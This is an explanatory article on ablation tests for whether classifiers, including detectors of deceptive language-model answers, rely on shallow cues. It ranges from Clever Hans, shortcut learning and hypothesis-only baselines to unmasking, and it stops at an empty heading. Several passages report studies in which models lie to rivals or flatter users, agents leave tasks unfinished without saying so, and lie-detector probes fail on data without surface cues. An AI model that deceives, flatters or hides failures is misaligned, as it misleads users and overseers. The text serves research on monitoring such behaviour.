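# Testing by Ablation Whether a Classifier Relies on a Few Shallow Cues

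## What it means for a detector to rest on shallow cues

An ablation test removes something from a system to find out what the system depends on. In AI safety, the system is often a detector, meaning a classifier that flags harmful text or a language model's deceptive answers. A detector can score close to 100% just because the two classes in its data happen to differ in length, in how often the word "not" appears, or in some stock phrase. Each of these is a shallow cue, a property of the input that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the label means. To test whether a detector depends on such cues, an experimenter removes the most heavily weighted ones, measures performance again, and repeats the process to see how fast performance falls.

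The best-known case of the problem is Clever Hans, Wilhelm von Osten's horse, who answered sums in Berlin in 1904 by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen looked for trickery that September and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with numerals on cards, as he reports in his 1907 book *Clever Hans*. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials; when nobody present knew it, he was right in 8% of 49. So the answer was coming from the people. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in two of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could see him despite the blinders.

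That is an ablation, in which the experimenter removes one source of information, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results. The 89% matters as much as the two right answers out of 35, because it rules out the explanation that the blinders upset the horse. A cue that is only partly removed can look as if it never mattered. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders was much less clear, because in 39 of its 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have concluded that Hans could get about half his answers right unaided, and Pfungst reports that several observers made this mistake.

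The signal was a tiny upward jerk of the questioner's head at the last tap. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signal at the wrong moment. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but kept his head still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

### The parts of a detector

Text classifiers can rely on equally simple cues. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in which people talk with two AI agents and try to tell which one is deceptive. It also tests a simple linear classifier on the same task. The classifier's features, or measurable properties of the input, are the rates of question marks, hedges (words such as "perhaps") and ellipses, plus word count, for each agent and as differences between the two. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and training finds the weights that best fit a set of labelled examples. Here the difference in question marks received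 a weight of 1.33, hedges 0.96, ellipses 0.78 and word count −0.61. Suppose one agent exceeds the other by one unit of question marks, half a unit of hedging and one unit of length. Those terms add up to 1.33 + 0.48 − 0.61 = 1.20. If nothing else contributes, logistic regression, the method used here, converts that sum into a probability of 0.77 that this agent is the deceptive one. None of these features is itself deception, since an honest agent can also hedge.

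A classifier can memorise its training data, so researchers score it on data not used in training. When examples are few, they use cross-validation. They split the data into, for example, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Tested this way, a classifier using question marks and hedges identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of sessions, 19 percentage points more than the human players did.

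The 75.6% is an accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy misleads when one class is rare. If one text in a hundred is deceptive, a program that always answers "honest" is 99% accurate. Most work on detectors therefore reports AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sometimes shortened to AUC), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two deceptive texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the deceptive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.5, positive examples tend to score lower than negative ones. Flipping the sign of every score turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*, so a detector at 0.05 separates the classes as well as one at 0.95, but ranks them in the reverse order.

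Many recent detectors take their features from a language model's activations instead of from the text itself. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model computes for every word or word fragment in a passage. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses activations as features where the example above used question marks; weights, training and AUROC work as before. A single activation seldom means anything to a person, so some researchers first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites them as a large set of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each one. Neither probes nor SAEs guarantee that a detector relies on more than shallow cues. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that ascribes human-like motives to models, points out that both may recover statistical regularities in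 the activations that the model does not use in its computation.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most of what it is meant to catch when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the runs that contained falsification.

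*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a probe that is almost perfectly wrong. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations cannot distinguish them. With rivals, they are opposites. On a model that reward training had taught to lie to every rival, the ally-trained probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show why it did better, but it does show that the truth could still be read from the activations despite the first probe's score.

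### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

A detector that rests on shallow cues has learned a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that does well on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the objects moved.

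Cross-validation does not protect against a shortcut, because the same coincidence appears in every part of the data. A shortcut differs in this way from ordinary overfitting, where a rule fits the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source.

A shortcut works because of a spurious correlation in the data, which Geirhos and colleagues call a "shortcut opportunity". The correlation need not be anyone's mistake. Cows really do stand on grass most of the time, so a network can recognize many of them by detecting grass, but it will miss a cow on a beach. Collecting more pictures of the same kind does not help much, since the new cows will be standing on grass as well. Shortcuts also occur in text. BERT, a widely used language model, beat chance at picking the right line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not".

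Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept images from a third institution, the Indiana University network, for testing. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A network trained on both sets reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions. That score suggests a good pneumonia detector, but how good it was depends on three questions that people often confuse.

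### Three separate questions

1. Do the data offer a shallow cue?
2. Does this detector use it?
3. Would the detector fail without it?

A baseline that uses only the cue answers question 1. Zech and colleagues ranked every patient by the average pneumonia rate at the patient's hospital, ignoring the image, and got an AUROC of 0.861. The cue was also easy to detect in the images, since a separate network trained to name the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of images from these two sites, partly because of metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Text datasets can fail the same check. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reached 0.715 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, with six surface features. But a high baseline doesn't show what a particular detector learned, because two detectors trained on the same dataset may have learned quite different rules.

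Question 2 calls for an intervention, which means changing the cue while holding everything else constant and seeing whether the output changes. Pfungst did this with his blinders and mistimed head-jerks. Zech and colleagues intervened on the training data. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, all with a pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only the split of cases between the two hospitals. With an even split, the AUROC on new images from those hospitals was 0.739. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899, although pneumonia was no easier to see in the images. Training on the skewed cohort even seems to have hurt performance at Indiana, where the AUROC was 0.641, against 0.732 for the balanced cohort, though the margins of error overlap.

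With a text detector, the experimenter can delete words from the input, drop features from the classifier, or remove a component of the activations. Keeping the detector frozen afterwards shows what it was using, while retraining it, as in the 2004 method called unmasking, shows how well it could do with the remaining features, which is closer to question 1.

Only data in which the cue is absent, constant or reversed can settle question 3, and the answer is usually a matter of degree. A classifier can use a shortcut and still be of some use without it. Within a single hospital the hospital cue is constant, and there the network that scored 0.931 overall scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). It scored 0.815 at Indiana. So the 0.931 depended a good deal on the hospital cue. But networks trained at one site alone scored only 0.725 and 0.756 at Indiana, so the joint network had evidently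 learned something about pneumonia as well. Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 has a range of 0.745 to 0.885.

### Why detectors of deception are especially exposed

Researchers who want to detect when a language model is deceiving its users have very few real cases to train on. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. The label depends on what the model believes and wants, which nobody can observe directly. Models have also been hard to coax out of their default role as honest assistants. Researchers therefore use staged examples of deception.

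Staged scenarios can be recognizable as staged. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. Smith and colleagues also asked the model to guess the most likely job of each prompt's author. It guessed AI safety researcher very often for MASK prompts but rarely for prompts from real applications. If a model can distinguish staged scenes from ordinary use, a probe on its activations can probably do so too. Such a probe would score well on any dataset where the lies are staged and the honest answers are not.

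von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how this plays out. In several training sets for lie detectors the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation, gives away the label by itself, because it orders the model to be honest or to deceive. The group's own test set had the same flaw in its first form. False answers came from a model playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, true answers from the same model as a "helpful assistant". On Llama 3.3 70B most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. To remove the flaw, the researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer distinguished them. A probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on contrasting orders to be honest or dishonest, went from 0.862 to 0.438. One by Cooney and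 colleagues, which reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?", went from 0.901 to 0.328.

A detector that keeps its score when one cue is removed may still rely on another. Removing the system-prompt cue barely changed the score of a probe by Cundy and Gleave, from 0.906 to 0.901. The probe's training pairs share a system prompt, so it could not have learned that cue. In another of the group's tests, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model replied either "(13)" or "[11]". The probe scored 0.032 on this test, apparently because it tracked whether the model followed the instruction.

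The falls have more than one possible cause, because moving the true answers under the character's prompt also made them unlikely and disobedient. The group also counts an answer as a lie when it contradicts what the default assistant would say. Someone who thinks an actor on stage is not lying would label the same data differently, and would object to a detector that flags actors. On that view the concern is false alarms, and *Position* reports many: the Goldowsky-Dill probes often flagged open sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games and plain translations of another person's deceptive line. Detectors' performance on unstaged lies is harder to judge. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) ranked lies told on instruction above truthful answers 90% to 100% of the time and spontaneous lies only 53% to 72% of the time, but the paper cautions that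 the spontaneous lies were subtle.

Researchers can stage deception more carefully. In one test in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports that probes detect sabotage effectively, the researchers first find an answer that a model gives ten times out of ten, then offer a hint that pushes it toward another. They discard responses that mention the hint, and they pair honest and deceptive answers to the same question. Such precautions remove only the cues that researchers have thought of. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues had designed around suspected cues, but its score fell to 0.171 when true and false answers shared a prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that there are further, unidentified cues.

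## First step: see how far surface features alone get

The easiest test requires no changes to the detector. The experimenter trains a second classifier on only surface features or only part of the input, and scores it on the same data. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure for partial input. The experimenter chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the shortened training set, and scores it on the shortened test set. If the limited classifier does well, the data can be solved to some extent without doing the task.

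### Judging a pair of sentences from one of them

This test became well known in natural language inference (NLI), where a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In one example from SNLI, a Stanford dataset of more than half a million pairs, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label: at least three people are on the dock (entailment), the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and she is not taking money for any of them (contradiction). Nobody could work out the right label for any of these pairs from its hypothesis alone.

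In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

To contradict a premise, the workers often added "no" or "nobody", or described people as sleeping. For a neutral hypothesis they tended to add a reason or a purpose, and for an entailed one they tended to replace "dog" with "animal" or cut words. This made length a cue too. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. To find the words that best indicated each label, the researchers ranked words by pointwise mutual information, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))],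 which is above zero when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos behind the premises show dogs.

In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten NLI datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. On one of them, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which saw both sentences, scored 80.6%. The model also scored 85.3% on Add-one RTE, but always guessing the most common label there would give the same score.

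*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers still work when language models write the NLI examples. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the language models may share writing patterns.

### Six features of an answer

TruthfulQA, in its current form, pairs a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions, many of them about popular misconceptions. *Judging by the Cover* reduces each of the 1,580 answers to six numbers, a set it names SURFACE6:

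- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- its rate of hedges, such as "probably"
- its number of words
- their average length
- how varied its vocabulary is

These numbers leave out the question itself. A logistic regression on them reaches the AUROC of 0.715 mentioned earlier and an accuracy of 0.689, using cross-validation that keeps both answers to a question in the same fold. To see what chance would give, the paper swaps the labels within randomly chosen pairs and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The average AUROC across these runs is 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.017, so chance does not explain 0.715.

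The paper then drops one feature at a time and retrains:

| Feature dropped | Accuracy | AUROC | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.689 | 0.715 | |
| Number of negation words | 0.625 | 0.641 | −0.074 |
| Rate of hedges | 0.680 | 0.707 | −0.007 |
| Number of words | 0.684 | 0.709 | −0.005 |
| Average word length | 0.688 | 0.690 | −0.025 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.689 | 0.718 | +0.003 |
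| Negation at the start | 0.689 | 0.714 | −0.001 |

A small loss in a leave-one-out table is poor evidence that a feature is unimportant, because features can overlap. The last row shows only a small loss for a negation at the start, but an answer that starts with "No" also contains a negation word, so when one of the two negation features is dropped, retraining shifts weight to the other. If two features were exact copies, dropping either one would not lower the AUROC at all, even if the classifier depended on them entirely. Dropping both negation features lowers the AUROC by 0.122, to 0.592, while their separate losses add up to only 0.075. The three features for length and variety show the same pattern, with a loss of 0.041 when dropped together and separate losses that add up to 0.027.

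The same six features do even better on two datasets of correct and invented answers. On HaluEval QA they reach 0.973, almost entirely because the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without the length and variety features, the score is 0.544. On the medical dataset MedHallu they reach 0.821, and length explains only part of that, since word count alone gets 0.710. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, they reach only 0.509. But a low score is only weak evidence that a dataset lacks shallow cues. The six features score just 0.591 on SNLI, yet a classifier that uses the counts of all the words gets about twice as many labels right there as guessing would.

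### Setting the baseline beside the detector

The usual text-only baseline for a probe or any other detector is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which weight the words and word pairs in a text more heavily when few other texts contain them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the text-only classifier and a baseline that always predicts the most common label. It also requires reporting the probe's lead over the stronger of the two.

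A probe's lead over surface features can be small. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. On responses from Gemma-3-12B, TF-IDF alone reached an AUROC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinion questions, and the probes added only 0.01 to 0.03. On Llama-3.1-8B, they added 0.03 to 0.08. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone also scored 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules).

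The words alone do not always reveal deception. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tries to predict where in its written reasoning a model commits to deceiving. TF-IDF baselines stay near chance, while classifiers trained on activations do better.

A fair comparison needs a strong baseline, and a baseline can be weak because it had too little training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the TF-IDF classifier for toxicity scores 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A baseline can also be weak because the experimenter chose the wrong feature. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares detectors of hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, with three measures of answer length. On Llama's answers, the best of the three was how much length varied across repeated answers to the same question. It averaged 0.751 over three sets of questions,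 close to the 0.773 of semantic entropy, an established method that checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning. On Mistral's answers, the same measure scored only 0.610, and average length was the best of the three, at 0.713.

When several baselines are tried and the best one is kept, part of its lead may be luck. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compare methods for finding the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. They choose the best simple rule on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average over many splits. The rule "name the last step" is right 67% to 96% of the time on their data.

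Naagarajan and Streif also built a detector for runs in which the agent leaves a task unfinished without saying so. It measures how far the agent's activations lie from those in successful runs. Its AUROC is 0.787, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.716 for simply counting the steps. Transcript length alone gets 0.640 overall, but 0.740 on airline tasks and 0.456 on retail tasks, where failed runs are slightly shorter than successful ones. When they subtract the part of each detector score that transcript length predicts, the detector's AUROC falls to 0.679. So the detector was picking up more than length, but not as much more as 0.787 suggests.

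### Cleaning a test set

Someone who finds a leak can try to repair the dataset by removing the examples that leak most. The best-known method is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of common-sense puzzles. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested it more widely in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). A language model first turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers. AFLite then splits the data at random many times, training a simple classifier on one part and testing it on the other. An example's predictability score is the share of its tests in which the classifier got its label right. AFLite discards the most predictable examples and repeats the process until the dataset reaches a target size or too few predictable examples are left. On SNLI, this cut 550,000 examples to 182,000, and a strong model's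 accuracy fell from 92% to 62%.

*Judging by the Cover* proposes a narrower method, Audit-Prune, which searches for the largest set of question pairs on which SURFACE6's AUROC is at most a chosen value.

1. Fit the logistic regression and note each feature's weight, β.
2. For each feature, find the average gap between true and false answers across the dataset, and the gap Δz within each pair, both in standard deviations.
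3. Score each pair as *b* = Σ |β| × |Δz| × *s*, summed over the six features, where *s* is 1 if the pair's gap points the same way as the average gap and 0 if not.
4. Remove the pair with the highest score, recompute everything, and repeat until the cross-validated AUROC is at or below the limit.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without breaking the limit.

Suppose true answers in the dataset contain more negation words on average than false ones and are slightly longer, and the weights are 0.8 for negation and 0.1 for length. A pair whose true answer is two standard deviations higher on negation and one lower on length scores 0.8 × 2 + 0 = 1.6. Length adds 0 because the difference runs against the dataset's trend. If the false answer had the extra negations instead, the pair would score 0 for negation and would be worth keeping because it helps offset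 the trend.

The recomputing in step 4 matters. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, which makes it a new cue. When *Judging by the Cover* scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUROC never fell below 0.583, perhaps for this reason. With recomputing and a limit of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, 89 of them restored in the last step, at an AUROC of 0.528.

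When AFLite keeps the same number of pairs, SURFACE6 still scores 0.603, and on random selections it scores 0.715. The comparison favors Audit-Prune, which removes pairs according to the same six features that the comparison measures. AFLite may well remove other cues that SURFACE6 cannot detect.

A better test in the same paper uses 131 new questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answers have the negations and hedges and the true ones are short and blunt. A classifier on top of Llama-3.2-3B, trained on all of TruthfulQA, picked the true answer 26.7% of the time, much worse than guessing. Training on the 476 cleaned pairs instead raised that to 45.0%, while training on random selections of 476 pairs gave 24.2%. With the cleaned pairs, five of nine such classifiers improved significantly, and none changed significantly on 131 questions with naturally written answers. Several of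 them had evidently learned to use the cues from the original data. The Llama classifier was still no better than guessing after training on the cleaned pairs, so it had not learned to recognize truth.

Whether negation is a shallow cue here is debatable. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, probably in large part because many questions ask what happens if someone does something supposedly unlucky or dangerous. The paper says that negation is often appropriate in such answers, but argues that in a general test of truthfulness, negation should not reveal so much about which answers are true. That seems right, since a classifier that has learned to label denials as true will mislabel false denials.

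Still, the pruning removes content along with style. Only 6 of 22 questions about superstitions survive, 3 of 16 about nutrition and 1 of 10 about politics, while all 11 in a category about location do. The paper calls the pruning broad, and every category keeps at least one pair, but the pruned test no longer covers quite the same material. It also ranks 14 language models slightly differently from the full version, with a rank correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random selections of the same size.

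AFLite carries the same risk on a larger scale because it removes easy examples regardless of why they are easy. In SNLI, the word "animal" is a sign of entailment, but a dog is an animal, and a model should learn that. Gururangan and colleagues therefore preferred to balance a cue across the labels instead of deleting the examples that contain it.

### What a leak says about the detector

A baseline's failure does not prove that the data are clean. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis. The label could be predicted only from the two code words together, so a classifier given one sentence could do no better than guess, but a classifier given both could score 100% without understanding anything. Real data have milder versions of this problem. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI, and adding just the last noun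 of the premise raised that to 74.6%. Given the extra word "camera", the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children who face a camera in these photos are usually smiling.

The choice of baseline can also hide a leak. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) treat the hallucination dataset HaluBench as free of the leak they found in HaluEval, because their text-similarity baseline scores about 0.50 on it. Two probes reach 0.91 there, which they count as a genuine success. But *Judging by the Cover* found that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test examples come word for word from HaluEval QA, and that SURFACE6 scores 0.971 on those. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a sample of 500, which may contain a smaller share of these examples, but the 0.91 still needs a check against answer length before anyone relies on it.

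A strong baseline does not show that the detector uses the same cue. Gururangan and colleagues found that the best of three NLI models was right on 93.4% of the SNLI examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and on 72.7% of those it got wrong, and concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But the second group may be harder, and the classifier's cues cannot explain 72.7% accuracy on examples where they point to the wrong answer.

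Srikanth and Rudinger tested the question directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took examples that a limited classifier had solved and rewrote the premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis the same. For example, one hypothesis says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks it through a green field, contradicts this. In the new premise the ox is carrying her across the Sahara, so the correct label is entailment. A model trained on both sentences of the leaky SNLI data correctly labeled 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when neutral became entailment. It had learned to use the premise most of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness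 to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covered more tasks, found that some models do rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

Matching the baseline's score doesn't prove that a classifier relies on surface features either. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag any detector whose AUROC is within 0.05 of their text baseline, and attribute its performance to the way the dataset was built. A score that close is a good reason for suspicion, but two systems can get the same score in different ways. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a word-counting classifier at finding the turn where an AI agent went wrong. Each was right on 82 of 163 failures, but both were right on only 36, slightly fewer than the 41 expected if their successes were unrelated.

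In another of Xu and Gao's experiments, detectors differed widely in how much they relied on the same leak. The data were logs from an agent that plays text games. Each run contained an inserted error, and in 310 of 311 runs the agent's written reasoning stopped right after it, so naming the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao then filled the gaps after the error with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1, which had not been trained on these logs, dropped from 58.8% to 54.6%. Four small models that had been trained on them dropped by between 31 and 99 points, from original scores of 99.7% to 100%. A classifier that had no access to where the reasoning stopped lost about 9 points, so the extra text itself explains at most about 9 points of the small models' losses.

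## Removing the best features round by round and plotting the curve

A surface-only baseline gives one score for all its cues together, so it doesn't show whether that score comes from two or three features or from hundreds of small differences. Koppel and Schler (2004), in *Authorship Verification as a One-Class Classification Problem*, introduced a method, now called unmasking, for telling these cases apart. They wanted to decide whether a given author wrote a given book when the real author might be someone nobody had thought of, and were not studying detectors.

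A classifier can learn to distinguish a book from its author's other works, so its success doesn't show that someone else wrote the book. *Measuring Differentiability* (Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow, 2007) compared *The House of the Seven Gables* in turn with works by Herman Melville, James Fenimore Cooper and Nathaniel Hawthorne. The classifier was right more than 98% of the time in all three comparisons, including the one with Hawthorne, who wrote the book.

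In the Hawthorne comparison, the classifier relied almost entirely on a few words. "He" is more common in *The Scarlet Letter* and "she" is more common in *Gables*, because of what the books are about and not who wrote them. Koppel and Schler hypothesized that two books by one author differ in only a few features, while books by different authors differ in many. If so, removing the best features should quickly ruin a classifier when the books share an author and barely hurt it when they don't. Accuracy fell suddenly when the classifier had to distinguish *Gables* from Hawthorne's other work, and slowly when it had to distinguish *Gables* from Melville's and Cooper's work.

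### The loop

The 2007 experiments used 21 nineteenth-century books by ten authors. The researchers cut each book into chunks of at least 500 words without splitting paragraphs, and each chunk served as one example. To test whether an author wrote a book, they pooled the author's other books and ran this loop:

1. Take the 250 words with the highest average frequency in the two sets of chunks, giving both sets equal weight.
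2. If one set has more chunks, discard the surplus at random.
3. Measure accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.
4. In the model from each fold, remove the three words with the largest positive weights and the three with the largest negative weights.
5. Retrain on the remaining words, measure accuracy again, and continue for ten rounds.

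Accuracies are averages over five runs with different random discards. Positive weights favor one set and negative weights the other, and each round removes words of both kinds, six in total. The procedure chooses these words separately in each fold, so the held-out chunks don't affect the choice.

To decide whether a curve had fallen fast enough, Koppel and Schler trained a second linear SVM on the curves. Its features were the accuracy after each round, the change over one round and over two, and the same drops sorted by size. Two of these features are almost enough to separate same-author curves from different-author ones. In every same-author curve, accuracy was below 89% after six rounds and the second-largest two-round drop was more than 16 points. Only 5 of the 189 different-author curves met both conditions.

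For the main test, Koppel and colleagues left out one book, trained the second SVM on curves from the other books, and then judged the missing book against each author. They got 19 of 20 same-author pairs and 181 of 189 different-author pairs right, or 95.7% overall. Always answering "different" would be right 90.4% of the time, so the 19 out of 20 is the more informative result. However, those 20 pairs give only 13 distinct curves, because when an author has only two books in the collection, testing the first against the second gives the same curve as testing the second against the first. The one same-author pair they missed involved George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion*. The false matches included Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor*, which the method assigned to both of her sisters.

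A one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around an author's known chunks and checks whether the new ones fall inside, correctly classified only 6 of the 20 same-author pairs and 143 of the 189 different-author pairs. A method related to unmasking counts how many words are individually informative about which set a chunk belongs to, and needs less computation because it involves no repeated training. It did better than the one-class SVM, correctly classifying 182 different-author pairs but still only 11 same-author pairs.

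### Why a long list of features hurts

Koppel and colleagues repeated the test with different settings. After ten rounds, the numbers of same-author pairs (out of 20) and different-author pairs (out of 189) that they classified correctly were:

| Words at the start | 3 removed per side | 6 removed per side | 10 removed per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 19 and 181 | 20 and 180 | 20 and 179 |
| 500 | 12 and 186 | 18 and 180 | 18 and 180 |
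| 1,000 | 11 and 188 | 14 and 184 | 16 and 182 |

Starting with 1,000 words and removing three per side each round leaves 940 after ten rounds. That is apparently still enough to tell two books by one author apart, so the curve has not yet fallen. Koppel and colleagues conclude that the loop must eventually reach a sufficiently small set of features. Until it does, the second SVM has little information and tends to output "different", the more common answer.

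The kind of word probably matters too. Koppel and colleagues chose 250 words because that was roughly the boundary between common words and words tied to a particular book, so a longer list brings in more of the shallow differences that the loop is supposed to remove. Similarly, an experimenter who starts with 10,000 word features in a detector and removes sixty may get a flat curve only because they stopped too early.

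Common words also reflect topic, which could have distorted the results. To check this, Koppel and colleagues used letters by three twentieth-century rabbis answering questions of ritual, business and family law. As they removed words, accuracy stayed high when the letters were by two rabbis on the same topic but fell when they were by one rabbi on different topics.

They also applied unmasking to a disputed collection of 524 such letters. Ben Ish Chai, a leading rabbinic scholar in nineteenth-century Baghdad, said he had found them in an archive, but historians believe he wrote them himself. The strongest features came from the standard sign-offs, which differed between this collection and his acknowledged letters, so the loop removed them first. Once those and other strong features were gone, the curve for Ben Ish Chai fell far below those for four other rabbis of the region. A classifier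 that used the sign-offs would have scored very well but led to the wrong conclusion that he had not written the disputed letters.

### Two detectors with the same score

A small calculation shows why the curve can separate detectors that a single score cannot. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve in both classes, independently of the others, and the two class means of feature *i* are *d*ᵢ standard deviations apart. The best classifier weights each feature by its *d*ᵢ. The class means of the weighted sum are then Σ*d*ᵢ² apart and its standard deviation is √Σ*d*ᵢ², so the classes end up √Σ*d*ᵢ² standard deviations apart. With equally common classes and a threshold halfway between them, the accuracy is

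Φ(½√Σ*d*ᵢ²),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean.

Detector A has three strong cues with *d* = 2 and forty weak features with *d* = 0.1, so its squared *d* values sum to 3 × 4 + 40 × 0.01 = 12.4. Detector B spreads the same 12.4 evenly over 43 features, so each has a *d* of about 0.54. Both detectors start with an accuracy of Φ(1.76), or 96.1%. The table shows how their accuracy changes as an experimenter removes the strongest remaining feature in each round and refits the weights.

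| Features removed | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 1 | 92.6% | 95.9% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 62.4% | 95.5% |
| 28 | 57.7% | 85.1% |

B needs 28 removals to fall as far as A falls in two. A's losses also grow, from 3.5 points to 7.3 and then 22.9, although its three cues are equally strong. Near the top of the scale, a classifier has more separation than it needs, so losing some barely lowers its score. Someone who removed only one feature from A would see a small dip and might conclude that the detector was robust.

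The curve measures how concentrated the evidence is, but the formula doesn't account for what the features mean. B's 43 features could all be shallow cues, and A's three strong ones could be features a good detector should use. The experimenter has to look at the removed features to judge whether they are shallow.

### Later uses of unmasking

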